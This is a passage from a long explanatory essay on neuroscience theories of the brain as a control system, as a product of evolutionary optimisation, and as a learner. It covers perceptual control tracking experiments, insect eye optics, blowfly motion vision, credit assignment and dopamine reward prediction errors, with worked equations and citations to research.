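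A failure of the model was more informative. In a note reprinted with the paper, Powers describes an experiment in which he and Richard Marken secretly reversed the connection between handle and cursor. For about 0.4 seconds, the person and the model both drove the cursor away from the target faster and faster, as a loop should when its feedback turns positive. Then the person recovered, but the model didn't. Marken and Powers fixed the model by adding a second loop that reversed the first whenever it detected a runaway. The shared runaway is strong evidence for the first loop, but the second has less support because they added it to fit a result they already had.

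In *Perceptual control models of pursuit manual tracking demonstrate individual specificity*, Parker, Tyson and colleagues (2017) fitted a model to each of 20 adults by adjusting its reference value, delay, gain and damping. A week later, each person's model predicted that person's new cursor movements with an average error of 1.82% of the target's range. Earlier studies had reported correlations of .98 over longer periods, but they tested only five people over one year and one person, Bourbon himself, over five years.

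These figures look more impressive than they are. Models fitted to other people did almost as well, with an error of 1.91% compared with 1.82%. Parker and colleagues had also chosen a difficulty at which each person stayed within 3% of the target, so any model that tracked the target well would be close to any person who did. The models captured far more about the task than about the individual, although the difference in error was statistically reliable and the settings for each person were fairly stable over the week.

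Even a control model that matched an animal's behaviour perfectly would not identify the neural circuit that produces it. *Toward Neuronal Implementations of Delayed Optimal Control* (2024) shows that different circuits of model neurons can produce the same controlled behaviour, and concludes that only data from the neurons themselves can show which circuit an animal uses.

### From the stretch reflex to the hypothalamus

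Some of the body's control loops are easy to find. *Time, control, and the nervous system* (Haimerl, Rodrigues and Paton, 2025) describes the nervous system as layers of controllers, beginning with the knee-jerk reflex. A tap below the knee stretches a thigh muscle. Sensors in the muscle, called spindles, detect the stretch and excite motor neurons in the spinal cord, which make the muscle shorten again.

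A second set of motor neurons adjusts the spindles, so the brain can shorten a muscle in two ways. It can drive the muscle directly, or it can adjust the spindles so that the muscle's current length registers as a stretch, which triggers the reflex that shortens the muscle. In the second case, a higher level changes a lower loop's reference value, as Powers's theory requires.

Other spinal circuits simplify the brain's job further. When experimenters stimulate certain points in the spinal cord, the limb pushes towards a particular position from wherever it is. A higher circuit that used these points would have to specify only where the limb should go, not which muscles should move it there.

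The brainstem, above the spinal cord, combines such movements into walking, chewing and swallowing. When experimenters separate a cat's brainstem from the higher parts of its brain, weak stimulation of one region of the midbrain makes the cat walk, and stronger stimulation makes it trot and then gallop, though its movements look mechanical and adapt poorly to new circumstances. The hypothalamus, a small region just above the brainstem, helps to determine whether the animal looks for food, water, a mate or somewhere to sleep. Haimerl and colleagues treat the spinal cord, brainstem and hypothalamus as largely fixed by evolution, and contrast them with the cortex, cerebellum and basal ganglia, which learn new ways to control behaviour throughout life.

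The anatomy supports layered control better than it supports Powers's version of it. According to Haimerl and colleagues, the brainstem largely governs the faster spinal loops by feedforward, sending commands at intervals without waiting to sense their effects. The hypothalamus also contains a clock, which helps the animal prepare for events before they produce any error. This clock keeps time even when cut off from the rest of the brain. Animals that have lost it regain a daily rhythm after a transplant from a newborn, and the new rhythm has the donor's period. Rats use their daily rhythm to anticipate meals, but they fail to anticipate a meal that comes once a day when experimenters make the days unnaturally short or long.

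Walking raises a similar problem. In the early twentieth century, Thomas Graham Brown found that a cat's spinal cord could still produce the rhythm of walking without signals from the senses. Yin suggests that the rhythm may belong to the output stage of a control loop, and that the loop normally adjusts the rhythm according to the error. That may be true of a cat walking normally, but when the sensory signals are removed, the rhythm continues without controlling anything.

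### Single neurons as controllers

Dmitri Chklovskii, a neuroscientist at the Flatiron Institute, thinks control begins with the single cell. His group completed the wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons, but he told Middlebrooks (2025), in *Dmitri Chklovskii outlines how single neurons may act*, that the diagram had brought no real progress in understanding how the worm produces its behaviour. He now suspects that a neuron's output serves to influence the neuron's own later input, through other neurons or through the body and the world.

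Moore, Genkin and colleagues (2024), in *The Neuron as a Direct Data-Driven Controller*, turn this into a model. In its simplest form, a neuron senses a quantity x and produces an output u, and a moment later x has become

x′ = ax + bu

where a describes how x changes by itself and b how strongly the neuron affects it. If the neuron "wants" x to be zero, its best output is u = −(a/b)x. For example, if x grows by 20% at each step (a = 1.2) and each unit of output adds half a unit to x (b = 0.5), the output should be −2.4x, because 1.2x − 1.2x = 0. The neuron doesn't know a or b. Moore and colleagues show that it can find the right response from its past inputs and outputs, without working out a and b separately.

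The model offers an explanation for a puzzling fact about learning. The connection from one neuron to another often grows stronger when the first fires just before the second, which makes sense if the first helped cause the second to fire. But the connection often grows weaker when the first fires just after the second, too late to have helped cause it to fire. If the second neuron is a controller, the late signal is useful because it provides information about the effects of that neuron's own output.

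Real neurons are noisy, and in this model they also need noise to learn the effect of their output. A neuron that always responded to x in exactly the same proportion could never separate that effect from what x would have done anyway. In simulations, a noiseless controller failed to adjust when a and b changed, but it adjusted once a small amount of random variation was added to its output.

So far this is a new interpretation of known facts. The simplest version of the model doesn't reproduce the full timing of the changes in connection strength. Moore and colleagues also haven't shown a neuron holding its input near a reference value against a disturbance, as the test for the controlled variable requires. Their model neuron sets its output by minimising a cost function, so it is an optimiser as well as a controller.

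### Is feedback too slow?

Signals take time to travel through nerves, and a loop that acts on old information can make an error worse. The equation for p holds only if the loop has time to settle. A loop like the control model in the tracking experiment becomes unstable when its gain multiplied by its delay exceeds π/2, or about 1.57. At a gain of 8.64 per second, the delay limit is about 0.18 seconds, and vision takes up at least 0.1 seconds of that. Bourbon and Powers left delay out of their model. Their test also favoured feedback because the hidden disturbance changed slowly, at no more than about one cycle every five seconds.

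The body copes with feedback delays partly by using faster loops for some corrections. Spinal reflexes take only tens of milliseconds and can resist a nudge before the eyes have registered it. Animals also learn to act on warnings. In Yin's account, a sound that regularly comes before a disturbance can start the correction early. A loop can also control a variable that includes a prediction. Someone following a smoothly moving target can aim for where its present speed will soon take it, instead of where it was a tenth of a second ago.

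Agliati, Urbano and colleagues (2025), in *Spiking Neurons as Predictive Controllers of Linear Systems*, built this kind of foresight into a simulated network. Each neuron fires only if its spike would bring the controlled system closer to its target. When this rule took into account only the immediate effect, a spike could push the system towards the target, only for momentum to carry it away again. For systems with position and velocity, such as a limb, the rule had to use a prediction of where the system would be a short time later. The network could make this prediction because Agliati and colleagues derived its connections from the equations of the system it controlled.

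So the brain can still be described as a control system despite delay, but delay undermines the claim that it can manage with simple error correction. Many researchers think the brain makes up for delay with internal models, which predict how the body will respond to a command. Yin objects that calculating the right forces in advance would require the brain to have information about the masses of the limbs, the properties of the muscles and much else. But a less complete prediction can still be useful if feedback corrects its errors.

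### Controlling for communism

Above muscles and positions, Powers's hierarchy has levels that control relationships, programs of action, principles and, at the top, what he called systems, such as a political creed. Slate Star Codex finds the lower levels persuasive but the upper ones hard to take seriously.

Powers's predictions about the lower levels, at least, can be tested. He expected loops at different levels to oscillate at different speeds when they became unstable. He assigned shaking at about ten cycles a second to the loops that control muscle tension, the tremor of Parkinson's disease at about three cycles a second to the next level, and the slower overshooting of purpose tremor to the level above that. The reviewer objects that Parkinson's disease usually involves the basal ganglia, whereas Powers placed the second level in the brainstem. If so, Powers made a specific error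 that a better map of the loops might correct.

The theory's claims about the upper levels are harder to test. Suppose Lenin is controlling for communism. If someone hides his pen and paper so that he can't write pamphlets, he should do more of some other communist activity to compensate. But if he becomes a rock star instead, a defender of the theory can say that he was really controlling for social status. The reviewer concludes that such claims can't be proved or refuted.

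This is a little unfair to the test, because status is also a guess, and an experimenter could disturb that next. Measurement is a more serious problem. In the heated room, we can calculate that the temperature should have fallen by 20 degrees and see that it fell by only 0.2. Nobody knows how far Lenin's communism should have fallen without his pen, so nobody can tell whether he resisted the fall. In *Motor Control as the Control of Perception*, Marken, Mansell and Khatib (2013) applied the test partway up the hierarchy by asking 16 students to control a shape, a motion or a sequence in an animated display. An experimenter can define a sequence on a screen exactly and disturb it by a known amount, which is not yet possible for a principle such as honesty.

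## The brain as a product of optimisation by evolution

Some parts of the nervous system work nearly as well as physics allows. On a dark night, a single photon, the smallest unit of light, measurably affects what people see. Rod cells in the retina sometimes signal a photon when none has arrived, which limits how reliably any later circuit could count photons. The circuits that receive these signals filter them in a way that suits both the signals and the noise and would be very hard to improve.

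In *Optimization principles, revisited* (2026), the theoretical physicist William Bialek proposes a general method based on such cases. A researcher assumes that a system performs as well as its constraints allow, then derives its structure from that assumption, ideally without adjusting any numbers to fit the data. This requires an exact definition of performance, a theory of what limits it, and predictions that could turn out to be wrong. Bialek doesn't simply argue that evolution has had long enough to get things right. It isn't clear what evolutionary theory predicts about rods, for example, because they use a great deal of energy and nobody knows how to weigh that against the benefit of seeing in dim light.

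### How wide should an insect's lenses be?

A fly or a bee has compound eyes, which consist of many small lenses that each supply roughly one pixel of the image. In 1952 the physiologist Horace Barlow worked out how wide the lenses should be to give the sharpest image. Treat the insect's head as a sphere of radius R covered with lenses of width d. Neighbouring lenses then point in directions that differ by an angle, in radians, of about

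spacing ≈ d/R

Narrower lenses therefore give finer pixels. But light spreads out when it passes through a narrow opening, an effect called diffraction, so each lens blurs the image over an angle of about

blur ≈ λ/d

where λ is the wavelength of the light. Narrower lenses blur more. The best compromise is where the two angles are equal:

d/R = λ/d, so d = √(λR)

For a wavelength of 0.5 micrometres and a head radius of 1 millimetre, the lens width d is √(0.5 × 1,000), or about 22 micrometres. Spacing and blur are then both about 1.3 degrees. Lenses half as wide would point 0.6 degrees apart but blur the image over 2.6 degrees, and lenses twice as wide would swap those two angles.

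Barlow tested the formula on insects from a Cambridge museum and found that lens width does grow with the square root of head radius. The physicist Richard Feynman later compared the formula with measurements from one species of bee, and it was right to within about 10%.

The formula leaves out much of what an eye has to do. In dim light, wider lenses are better because they catch more photons. In fast, twisting flight, the image blurs, so finer pixels do not help. Bialek therefore expects only big, slow insects that fly in bright sunshine to reach the diffraction limit, and reports that this is broadly correct.

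Heras and Laughlin, in *Investments in photoreceptors compete with investments in optics to determine eye design*, examined 12 regions of the eyes of seven fly species. In 11 of them, neighbouring lenses pointed at least twice as far apart as diffraction required. A fruit fly's lenses, for example, are 16.5 micrometres wide, which by Barlow's formula gives a blur of about 1.7 degrees, but they point about 5 degrees apart. Heras and Laughlin also built a fuller model, which included the resources used by the light-sensitive cells behind the lenses and scored eyes by the information they capture. Most of the flies' eyes didn't match this model's optimum either, although they divided their volume efficiently between lenses and light-sensitive cells. Barlow's formula is therefore a better guide to how lenses vary across species than to the design of any particular eye.

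### A neuron close to the physical limit

The blowfly has a neuron called H1 that responds to movement across a wide area of its view. In *Statistical Reliability of a Blowfly Movement-Sensitive Neuron*, de Ruyter van Steveninck and Bialek describe recording from H1 for 11 hours while a fly watched a random pattern of bars make about 200,000 small jumps. Someone who saw only the neuron's spikes from a single response could tell a jump of 0.12 degrees from one of 0.24 degrees about 75% of the time. The difference between these jumps is about a tenth of the angle between neighbouring receptors in the fly's eye.

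This is possible because a jump too small to move the image from one receptor to the next still slightly changes the brightness at every receptor, and the brain can pool these changes. Photons arrive at random, however, so each receptor's measurement of brightness is noisy. If N receptors each count n photons, the ratio of signal to noise is roughly

N × n × C² × (θ/φ)²

where C is the contrast of the pattern, θ the size of the movement and φ the width of the blur. In the experiment, N was about 1,000, n about 100 and C about 0.1, which makes the ratio 1,000 × (θ/φ)². Signal and noise are equal when θ is about a thirtieth of φ, or 0.04 degrees. By this rough calculation, H1 comes within a factor of three or four of the limit. Bialek reports that a more careful one, using the measured noise of the receptors, puts it within a factor of two for about the first 30 milliseconds of its response.

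After that, H1 falls behind. De Ruyter van Steveninck and Bialek suggest that a flying fly needs quick, rough updates more than slow, accurate ones, and point out that a fly chasing another reacts in about 30 milliseconds. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the result. They also calculated their limit for an array of 2,650 correlators, a particular kind of motion detector. Whether H1 was close to the best possible performance therefore depends on whether a correlator is the best detector, and at first sight it looks like a bad one.

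### Why a wrong calculation can be the best one

Suppose a pattern gets brighter towards the right by 2 units per degree and moves right at 10 degrees per second. At any fixed point, the brightness falls by 20 units per second. Dividing 20 by 2 gives the correct speed. If the contrast doubles, the figures become 40 and 4, and the answer is still 10.

A correlator delays the signal from one receptor and multiplies it by the signal from a neighbour. This is roughly the same as multiplying the two figures instead of dividing them. Doubling the pattern's contrast raises the result from 40 to 160, so the estimated speed quadruples although the real speed hasn't changed. Flies make this kind of mistake, and people do too in some conditions.

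Division is the right calculation when there is no noise. But where brightness hardly varies across space, a small error can make the result badly wrong. If the figures are 2 and 0.2, the speed is again 10, but an error of 0.1 in the second figure changes the answer to 6.7 or 20, and a slightly larger error can make it almost infinite. It is safer to guess a low speed whenever the pattern is faint. The guess will usually be too low, but it avoids enormous errors.

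More exactly, the estimate with the smallest average squared error is the average of all the speeds at which the animal would receive the same signals. In simplified form, Bialek's result for fly vision is

estimated speed = −(c × s)/(A + s²)

where c is how fast brightness changes at a point, s is how steeply it changes across space, and A is a constant that depends on the statistics of images and movements. When s² is much larger than A, this is −c/s, the division. When s² is much smaller, A is nearly all of the denominator and the estimate is proportional to c × s, as in a correlator.

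To find out which case applies outdoors, Sinha, Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck (2018), in *Optimal local estimates of visual motion in a natural environment*, carried a camera with the resolution of a fly's eye on a half-hour walk in the woods, while gyroscopes recorded how it turned. For each combination of c and s, the researchers calculated the camera's average speed of rotation, which is the best possible estimate from those two figures. For most of the data, this average behaved like the correlator's product, and signs of division appeared only where brightness changed steeply. The reason is that the brightness of a small patch of woodland is an unreliable guide to how fast one is turning. Noise in the camera can't explain the result, because each pixel collected about 700,000 times as much light as one in a fly's eye. *The FlEye camera* (Edelson, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes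 an improved camera, whose recordings give estimates of a similar form.

The theory also predicts that a fly should switch to division when the signal is strong enough. *Fly motion vision is based on Reichardt detectors* (2004) reports tests of this over a wide range of brightness and contrast, in which the fly's neurons behaved like correlators throughout. If so, the fly's calculation isn't the best one for every signal. But signals strong enough to favour division were rare in the woods, so a fly that always used a correlator would lose little. The loss might differ during aerobatics, because a person carried the camera and it turned only about as fast as a fly in fairly straight flight.

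### Gould and Lewontin's spandrels

In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked the habit of explaining every trait as an adaptation. They called it the Panglossian paradigm, after the character in Voltaire's *Candide* who thinks he lives in the best of all possible worlds. Their example was the spandrels of San Marco cathedral in Venice, the curved surfaces where the dome meets the arches. A dome on arches needs something there, and the artists fitted their pictures to these surfaces so well that a visitor might think the architect had designed the spandrels to hold them. Gould and Lewontin argued that many traits are likewise by-products, or consequences of how bodies develop.

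Bialek treats the spandrel example as a caution rather than an objection. Many shapes would display the pictures well, but few would hold up a dome. The spandrels are a good solution to the problem of holding up a dome, which is harder than the one the visitor had in mind. Researchers should therefore look for problems that are hard to solve.

This is good advice, but following it means accepting much of Gould and Lewontin's point. Someone who measured only how well the spandrels displayed pictures would find excellent performance and draw the wrong conclusion about why they exist. Good performance at a task doesn't by itself show that evolution selected for that task. Barlow's result is stronger evidence because the simplest by-product explanation predicts a different pattern. If insects' bodies merely scaled up, a head four times as large would have lenses four times as wide. Barlow's formula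 predicts lenses only twice as wide, and his measurements agree with it. Some other rule of growth could produce the same pattern, but we would then have to explain why insects follow it.

### Why individuals differ

Another objection is that nervous systems vary too much for evolution to have tuned them. In some invertebrates, researchers can find the same neuron in every individual, but its connection strengths and its numbers of ion channels (the proteins that let electric current through its membrane) vary widely between animals. If one combination of these values is best, most animals don't seem to have it.

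This objection assumes that performance drops sharply away from the best settings. We can picture performance as a landscape, where each place is a combination of settings and its height is how well that combination works. If the best combination is on a narrow spike in rough terrain, evolution is unlikely to find it by small steps, and small differences between individuals will be disastrous. If it is on a broad plateau, evolution can find it easily and individuals can differ without much harm.

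Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025) calculated the shape of this landscape for several systems in *Optimization and variability can coexist*. For the eye, they compared how much information about natural scenes 1,141 receptors would capture if arranged in a regular lattice or scattered at random. The lattice always captured more, but only by a few percent. People therefore lose almost nothing by having irregular retinas that differ from person to person. Insects have less freedom because the distance between their receptors is also the width of a lens, so an irregular arrangement would make many lenses the wrong width.

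Bauer and colleagues also studied a model of three types of neuron that produce a feeding rhythm in crabs, with 20 settings for the numbers of ion channels. Near the best settings, the loss of performance is approximately

½(λ₁x₁² + λ₂x₂² + … + λ₂₀x₂₀²)

Each x is the distance of some combination of settings from its best value, and each λ measures how much that distance matters. The largest λ was about 10 billion times the smallest. Because the loss depends on the square of the distance, some combinations can vary 100,000 times as much as others for the same loss. So if selection keeps the circuit close to its best performance, we should expect the settings to vary widely between crabs.

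Having more settings can even reduce the average loss from variation. For a given amount of variation per setting, this loss is proportional to the number of settings multiplied by the geometric mean of the λs. Suppose the largest λ is 1 and each of the others is a tenth of the one before. With three settings, the product is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. With 21, it is only 21 × 10⁻¹⁰, because most of the added settings hardly matter.

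These calculations considerably weaken the objection from variability, though they probably overstate the crab's freedom. They scored the model on one feature at a time, such as the length of each cycle or the share of the cycle in which a neuron fires, but a real crab has to get all of these right together.

### When many settings are nearly optimal

If near-optimal settings are so common, it is less impressive that an animal has them. Bialek himself warns that maximising performance predicts little when random mechanisms already perform well. The retina, for example, captures nearly as much information as possible, but it would do nearly as well if its receptors were scattered at random. Its performance is therefore almost no guide to where the receptors are, and poor evidence that evolution selected their positions.

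The insect's lens is a better case, but even there the optimum is fairly flat. If we combine spacing and blur by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, a lens 20% too wide makes the image only 3% less sharp, whereas one twice as wide makes it 46% less sharp. We should therefore expect lenses to be close to the optimal size, but not exactly that size. Heras and Laughlin found a similar plateau in their fuller model, and called it "bad news for investigators who set out to establish that eyes are optimised". The plateau also means that insect eyes can specialise in one task without losing much general performance.

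A flat landscape also makes it harder to distinguish the best from the adequate. Sipling, Zhang and Di Ventra (2026), in *A Critical Assessment of the Brain Criticality Hypothesis*, suggest that the brain's performance may only have to pass a threshold, after which saving energy matters more. Bauer and colleagues deny that their view is a retreat to "good enough". But in their calculation, selection holds average performance at a certain level and lets the settings vary as much as that level permits. Selection for adequate performance would give the same result if the adequate level were high. Both views predict that settings should vary most where variation harms performance least. Confirming this would therefore show that researchers had chosen a relevant measure of performance, but not that evolution had maximised it. Comparing performance with a physical limit, as in the experiments on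 H1, is a more direct test.

### Optimised or optimising?

Even if evolution has made the brain close to optimal, the brain itself need not optimise anything. Bialek searched mathematically for the calculation with the smallest average error, but a fly can use that calculation without searching for it or learning how large its errors are.

We can't infer the mechanism from the best formula either. *A common directional tuning mechanism of Drosophila motion-sensing neurons* describes two rival models of how a fly detects the direction of motion. One strengthens signals from movement in a neuron's preferred direction, as the correlator does, and the other suppresses signals from movement in the opposite direction. *Neuron unites two theoretical models on motion detection* reports that researchers at the Max Planck Society concluded that the fly's T4 cells do both.

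The evidence also comes mainly from the senses, where physics sets a clear limit on performance. Edelson and colleagues say this evidence encourages them to apply optimisation principles "at least in this small corner of the fly's brain". No comparable limit is known for choosing a mate or deciding where to live, so nobody can say how close a brain comes to the best possible performance on those tasks.

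Some optimisation-like changes happen within a fly's life. Its motion-sensitive neurons adjust to changes in brightness and in the speed of what it sees, and in some cases these adjustments maximise the information the neurons transmit. But a neuron could do this by following a fixed rule supplied by evolution, such as responding less strongly when recent movements have been fast. Learning from the results of earlier attempts, as when practice makes a movement less tiring, would be stronger evidence that a brain itself optimises.

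## The brain as a learner that optimises costs and rewards

A pianist who practises a difficult passage for a week plays it faster and with fewer mistakes. Evolution can't have prepared her for that passage, so her brain must have changed in a way that improved her playing. *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (Marblestone, Wayne and Kording, 2016) argues that such changes are optimisation and that they happen in much of the brain.

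Almost any system can be described as optimising something. Physicists can describe even a falling stone, which does not learn, as minimising a quantity called action. Marblestone and colleagues therefore make the narrower claim that the brain has mechanisms that adjust individual neurons so that each contributes to a better overall result, and other mechanisms that determine what counts as better.

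They divide the claim into three hypotheses. The first is that the brain optimises cost functions. The neurons in an area change their properties, especially the strengths of their connections, and so get better at whatever that area's cost function measures. The second is that these cost functions differ between areas and change with age. One area might reduce movement errors while another reduces surprise at what the eyes see. An infant's brain might first find faces with a crude built-in rule, such as two dots above a line, and later use what it has learned about faces to tell expressions apart.

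The third hypothesis is that this optimisation happens within a structure that evolution supplied. For example, areas with many looping connections may suit short-term memory, and the basal ganglia may suit choosing between actions. Marblestone and colleagues argue that without such a structure and a suitable sequence of costs, even a powerful general learner might not learn what a person needs to know in the order they need it.

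In 2019 Blake Richards, Timothy Lillicrap and many colleagues turned similar ideas into a research framework. They proposed explaining brain areas the way engineers explain an artificial neural network, a computer model of simple units with adjustable connections. Engineers describe the network's objective function, learning rule and architecture rather than listing what each unit responds to.

The brain's objective functions have turned out to be hard to identify. *Beyond the reducing valve*, published in 2026, describes a large comparison in which artificial networks with very different architectures and objective functions predicted the brain's visual representations almost equally well. A close match between a trained network and the visual brain is therefore weak evidence that both learned by optimising the same thing. Better evidence would come from finding the signals that change connections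 during learning and seeing what happens when an experimenter alters those signals.

### Which connections should change?

When a pianist hits a wrong note, most of the roughly 100 trillion connections in her brain did not contribute to the mistake. Working out how much each connection contributed to a result is called the credit assignment problem.

Suppose a signal of 1 passes through two connections in a row. The first multiplies it by w₁ = 0.5 and the second by w₂ = 2, so the output is 1, but it should have been 2. If the cost is half the squared error, it is

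C = ½(w₁w₂ − 2)² = 0.5

A brain could learn by strengthening one connection slightly, keeping the change if the cost falls, and moving on to the next connection. Marblestone and colleagues call this "twiddling". It works, but a brain that tested a thousand connections a second would need about 3,000 years to adjust each one once. Varying all the connections together is no faster, because the effect of each is hard to separate from the effects of the others. Varying the activity of whole neurons reduces this problem, because the brain has about a thousand times fewer neurons than connections.

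Calculus gives the answer without any trials. The cost changes with each connection at these rates:

for w₁: (w₁w₂ − 2) × w₂ = −1 × 2 = −2

for w₂: (w₁w₂ − 2) × w₁ = −1 × 0.5 = −0.5

Both rates are negative, so strengthening either connection lowers the cost, and a small change to the first has four times the effect of the same change to the second. Strengthening them by a tenth of these amounts, to 0.7 and 2.05, raises the output to 1.435 and lowers the cost to about 0.16. Backpropagation, the standard way to train artificial neural networks, does the same for networks with many layers, working backwards from the output.

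Backpropagation is difficult for a brain because the rate for the first connection depends on the strength of the second. Connections between neurons mostly carry signals one way, and nothing obvious at the first connection indicates how strong a later one is. Many researchers used to think this ruled out backpropagation in the brain, but experiments with artificial networks showed, surprisingly, that a network can learn when errors travel back through separate connections with fixed, random strengths. This is called feedback alignment. If the strength of the backward connection in the example were 0.7 instead of 2, the first connection would change by less, but still in the right direction. In larger networks, the forward connections gradually adapt to the random backward ones until the returning errors become useful. Marblestone and colleagues report that this works nearly as well as backpropagation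 on a variety of tasks, as long as the forward and backward connections roughly agree in sign and something keeps their strengths within bounds.

A neuron would also need to keep the error separate from its ordinary signal. It might do this in its dendrites, the branches that receive input, which can be active somewhat independently of the cell body. Models that learn by these methods show only that a brain could assign credit in these ways.

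Feng and Du (2026), in *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain*, object that the brain has no central teacher to supply explicit errors. But it may not need one if, as Marblestone and colleagues propose, one part of the brain can compute the error for another. Feng and Du also mention a finding that poses a bigger problem. Researchers who imaged individual connections in mice found that different branches of the same neuron followed different learning rules, and that some connections changed whether or not the neuron as a whole was firing. Several rules could still lower the same cost, but a theory that applies the same rule to every connection looks too simple.

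The evidence is much better for a cruder teaching signal, which reaches many neurons at once and depends on whether things went better or worse than expected.

### The reward prediction error

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Many versions of it rely on the reward prediction error, which is the reward plus the discounted next value minus the current value:

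δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward just received, and V is the value of a situation, the total reward the learner expects from then on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. After each step, the learner multiplies δ by a fraction called the learning rate and adds the result to V(now).

Suppose a tone always comes before a drop of juice worth 1. Let the learning rate be 0.1 and, for simplicity, let γ be 1. The tone's value starts at 0, so the first drop of juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the value rises to 0.1. The second drop produces an error of 0.9, which raises the value to 0.19. The value passes 0.9 after 22 pairings. Once it reaches 1, the juice produces no error, and if the juice doesn't arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

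Learning has moved the positive error from the juice to the tone, the first reliable sign of juice. Nothing predicts the tone, so the value just before it is 0, and the error when it sounds is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1.

This is optimisation in a precise sense, because each update moves the prediction a step down the slope of a cost, defined as half the squared difference between the juice and the prediction. This cost measures only how wrong the prediction is, so an animal that lay still and starved could predict its rewards perfectly. To gain more reward, the animal must also use the values to choose what to do.

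In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that the activity of dopamine neurons, midbrain cells that release the chemical dopamine, resembles this error. In monkeys, these neurons fired a burst when juice arrived unexpectedly. After training, they fired the burst at the cue that predicted the juice instead, and if the juice didn't come, they fell quiet when it was due.

Later experiments made the match more exact. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, a review from 2010, reports that the response to a cue grows with both the probability and the size of the reward, and is the same for any combination of the two with the same average. An even chance of two drops should therefore produce the same response as one certain drop. *Updating dopamine reward signals* (2013) describes a multi-step task in which the activity of monkeys' dopamine neurons closely followed the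 calculated error from step to step.

A dopamine signal can match the error without causing learning. To test whether dopamine does cause learning, researchers have made dopamine neurons sensitive to light and activated them with a laser. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* reviews these experiments. Mice learned to press a lever that activated their own dopamine neurons, and some kept pressing even when it also shocked their feet.

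*A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) examines how the brain might calculate the error through a loop between dopamine neurons and the nucleus accumbens. The accumbens is part of the striatum, the main input area of the basal ganglia. When experimenters drove certain accumbens neurons with a long train of pulses, dopamine activity settled below its normal level, and faster pulses made it settle lower. The formula predicts this because, with no reward and a constant value V, the error is γV − V, which is −0.1 if V is 1 and γ is 0.9. Dopamine also strengthened the accumbens neurons' responses to stimuli that had come just before it. The loop can therefore both calculate the error and learn from it, although artificial pulses can't show how much of an animal's ordinary learning depends on this.

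### More than one error

In the classic version of the theory, every dopamine neuron carries the same number, which can be identical for very different rewards. If γ is 0.5 per second, a reward of 1 due in one second and a reward of 8 due in four seconds both have a value of 0.5. A second neuron with a γ of 0.9 would distinguish them, because its values for the two rewards would be 0.9 and about 5.2.

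Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, looked for this kind of variety in mice. Each of four odours predicted water after a different delay, from 0.6 to about 9.4 seconds. Some of the 50 dopamine neurons they analysed responded strongly only to the odour for the shortest delay, while the responses of others declined gradually as the delay grew. The estimated discount factors averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. The researchers could use the pattern of responses across neurons to work out when the water was due.

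Masset and colleagues also recorded 43 of the neurons while the mice travelled along a virtual track towards a reward. The neurons' discount factors in the two tasks had a correlation of 0.45, which suggests that discounting is partly a fixed property of the cell. It is less clear how the mice use this information, because the discounting visible in their licking as they waited for water was unrelated to the discounting in their neurons.

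A companion paper led by Margarida Sousa, *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (2025), added the size of the reward. The Champalimaud Foundation's *Many Possible Futures* (2025) describes some neurons as more "optimistic", responding more to unexpectedly large rewards, and others as "pessimistic", reacting more to disappointments. Their combined activity formed a map of how large a reward might be and when it might come. Simulated animals with such a map could change strategy quickly, for example by preferring small, early rewards when hungry.

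Some of the data behind the map are limited. Of the 43 identified neurons, 29 came from two of the six mice. The theory also predicts that the neurons should adapt to the delays an animal experiences. When the experimenters removed the longest delay, the discount factors fell as predicted, but the result was only just significant (p = 0.04). When they removed the shortest delay, the predicted rise was not clear (p = 0.3).

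Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found a prediction error that does not depend on reward. Mice heard a burst of mostly high or mostly low tones and had to go to the left or right port accordingly. The researchers measured dopamine in the tail of the striatum and proposed that it signals how unexpected the animal's own action is. If a mouse goes left half the time on hearing low tones, going left produces an action prediction error of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Once it goes left 95% of the time, the error is only 0.05.

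Dopamine in the tail behaved much as this predicts. It rose when a mouse turned towards the side opposite the recording site, and the rise shrank as the mouse learned the task. The rise grew again when an unfamiliar noise replaced the familiar sound, and it didn't depend on whether the reward was larger or smaller than expected. When the researchers triggered dopamine there at the moment of choice, mice gradually became more likely to repeat that choice when they heard that kind of sound. Triggering it when the outcome arrived had no such effect.

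On its own, an action prediction error doesn't help a learner find rewards. In a simulation by Greenstreet and colleagues, a learner with only action prediction errors started out choosing at random and never improved, because it strengthened both choices equally. A learner with reward prediction errors learned the task, and one with both kinds of error learned it faster. In mice, silencing neurons in the tail of the striatum made little difference early in training and had consistent effects only once the mice were right more than about 65% of the time. This supports the idea that the tail of the striatum takes over habits that another system has already learned.

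Other things must also affect dopamine in the tail, because the task's events and the mouse's choices explained only about 5.5% of its variation there, against 31% in the ventral striatum, where dopamine followed reward. Dopamine in the tail also responds to threats such as puffs of air, even in the same mice. Dopamine also tracks some prediction errors that concern neither reward nor action. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) found that dopamine in rats tracked errors in predicting neutral cues before those cues had any connection with reward.

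### Does dopamine drive movement?

Animals usually move when a cue or a reward arrives, so a neuron that controls movement could look like one that responds to reward. Yin's group raised this problem in *Beyond reward prediction errors* (Barter, Li and colleagues, 2015). They let mice move freely on a small platform, tracked the animals' heads on video and recorded 106 probable dopamine neurons. The neurons fired in bursts after cues and rewards, as in earlier experiments, but their activity also followed the speed or acceleration of the head in particular directions. In three mice that received puffs of air on some trials and sugar water on others, the relationship between neural activity and head movement was similar on both kinds of trial. Activating dopamine neurons with light also made mice move.

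Barter and colleagues conclude that dopamine adjusts the gain of a loop that controls movement. In the heated room, this would be like changing how much heat the system produces for each degree of error.

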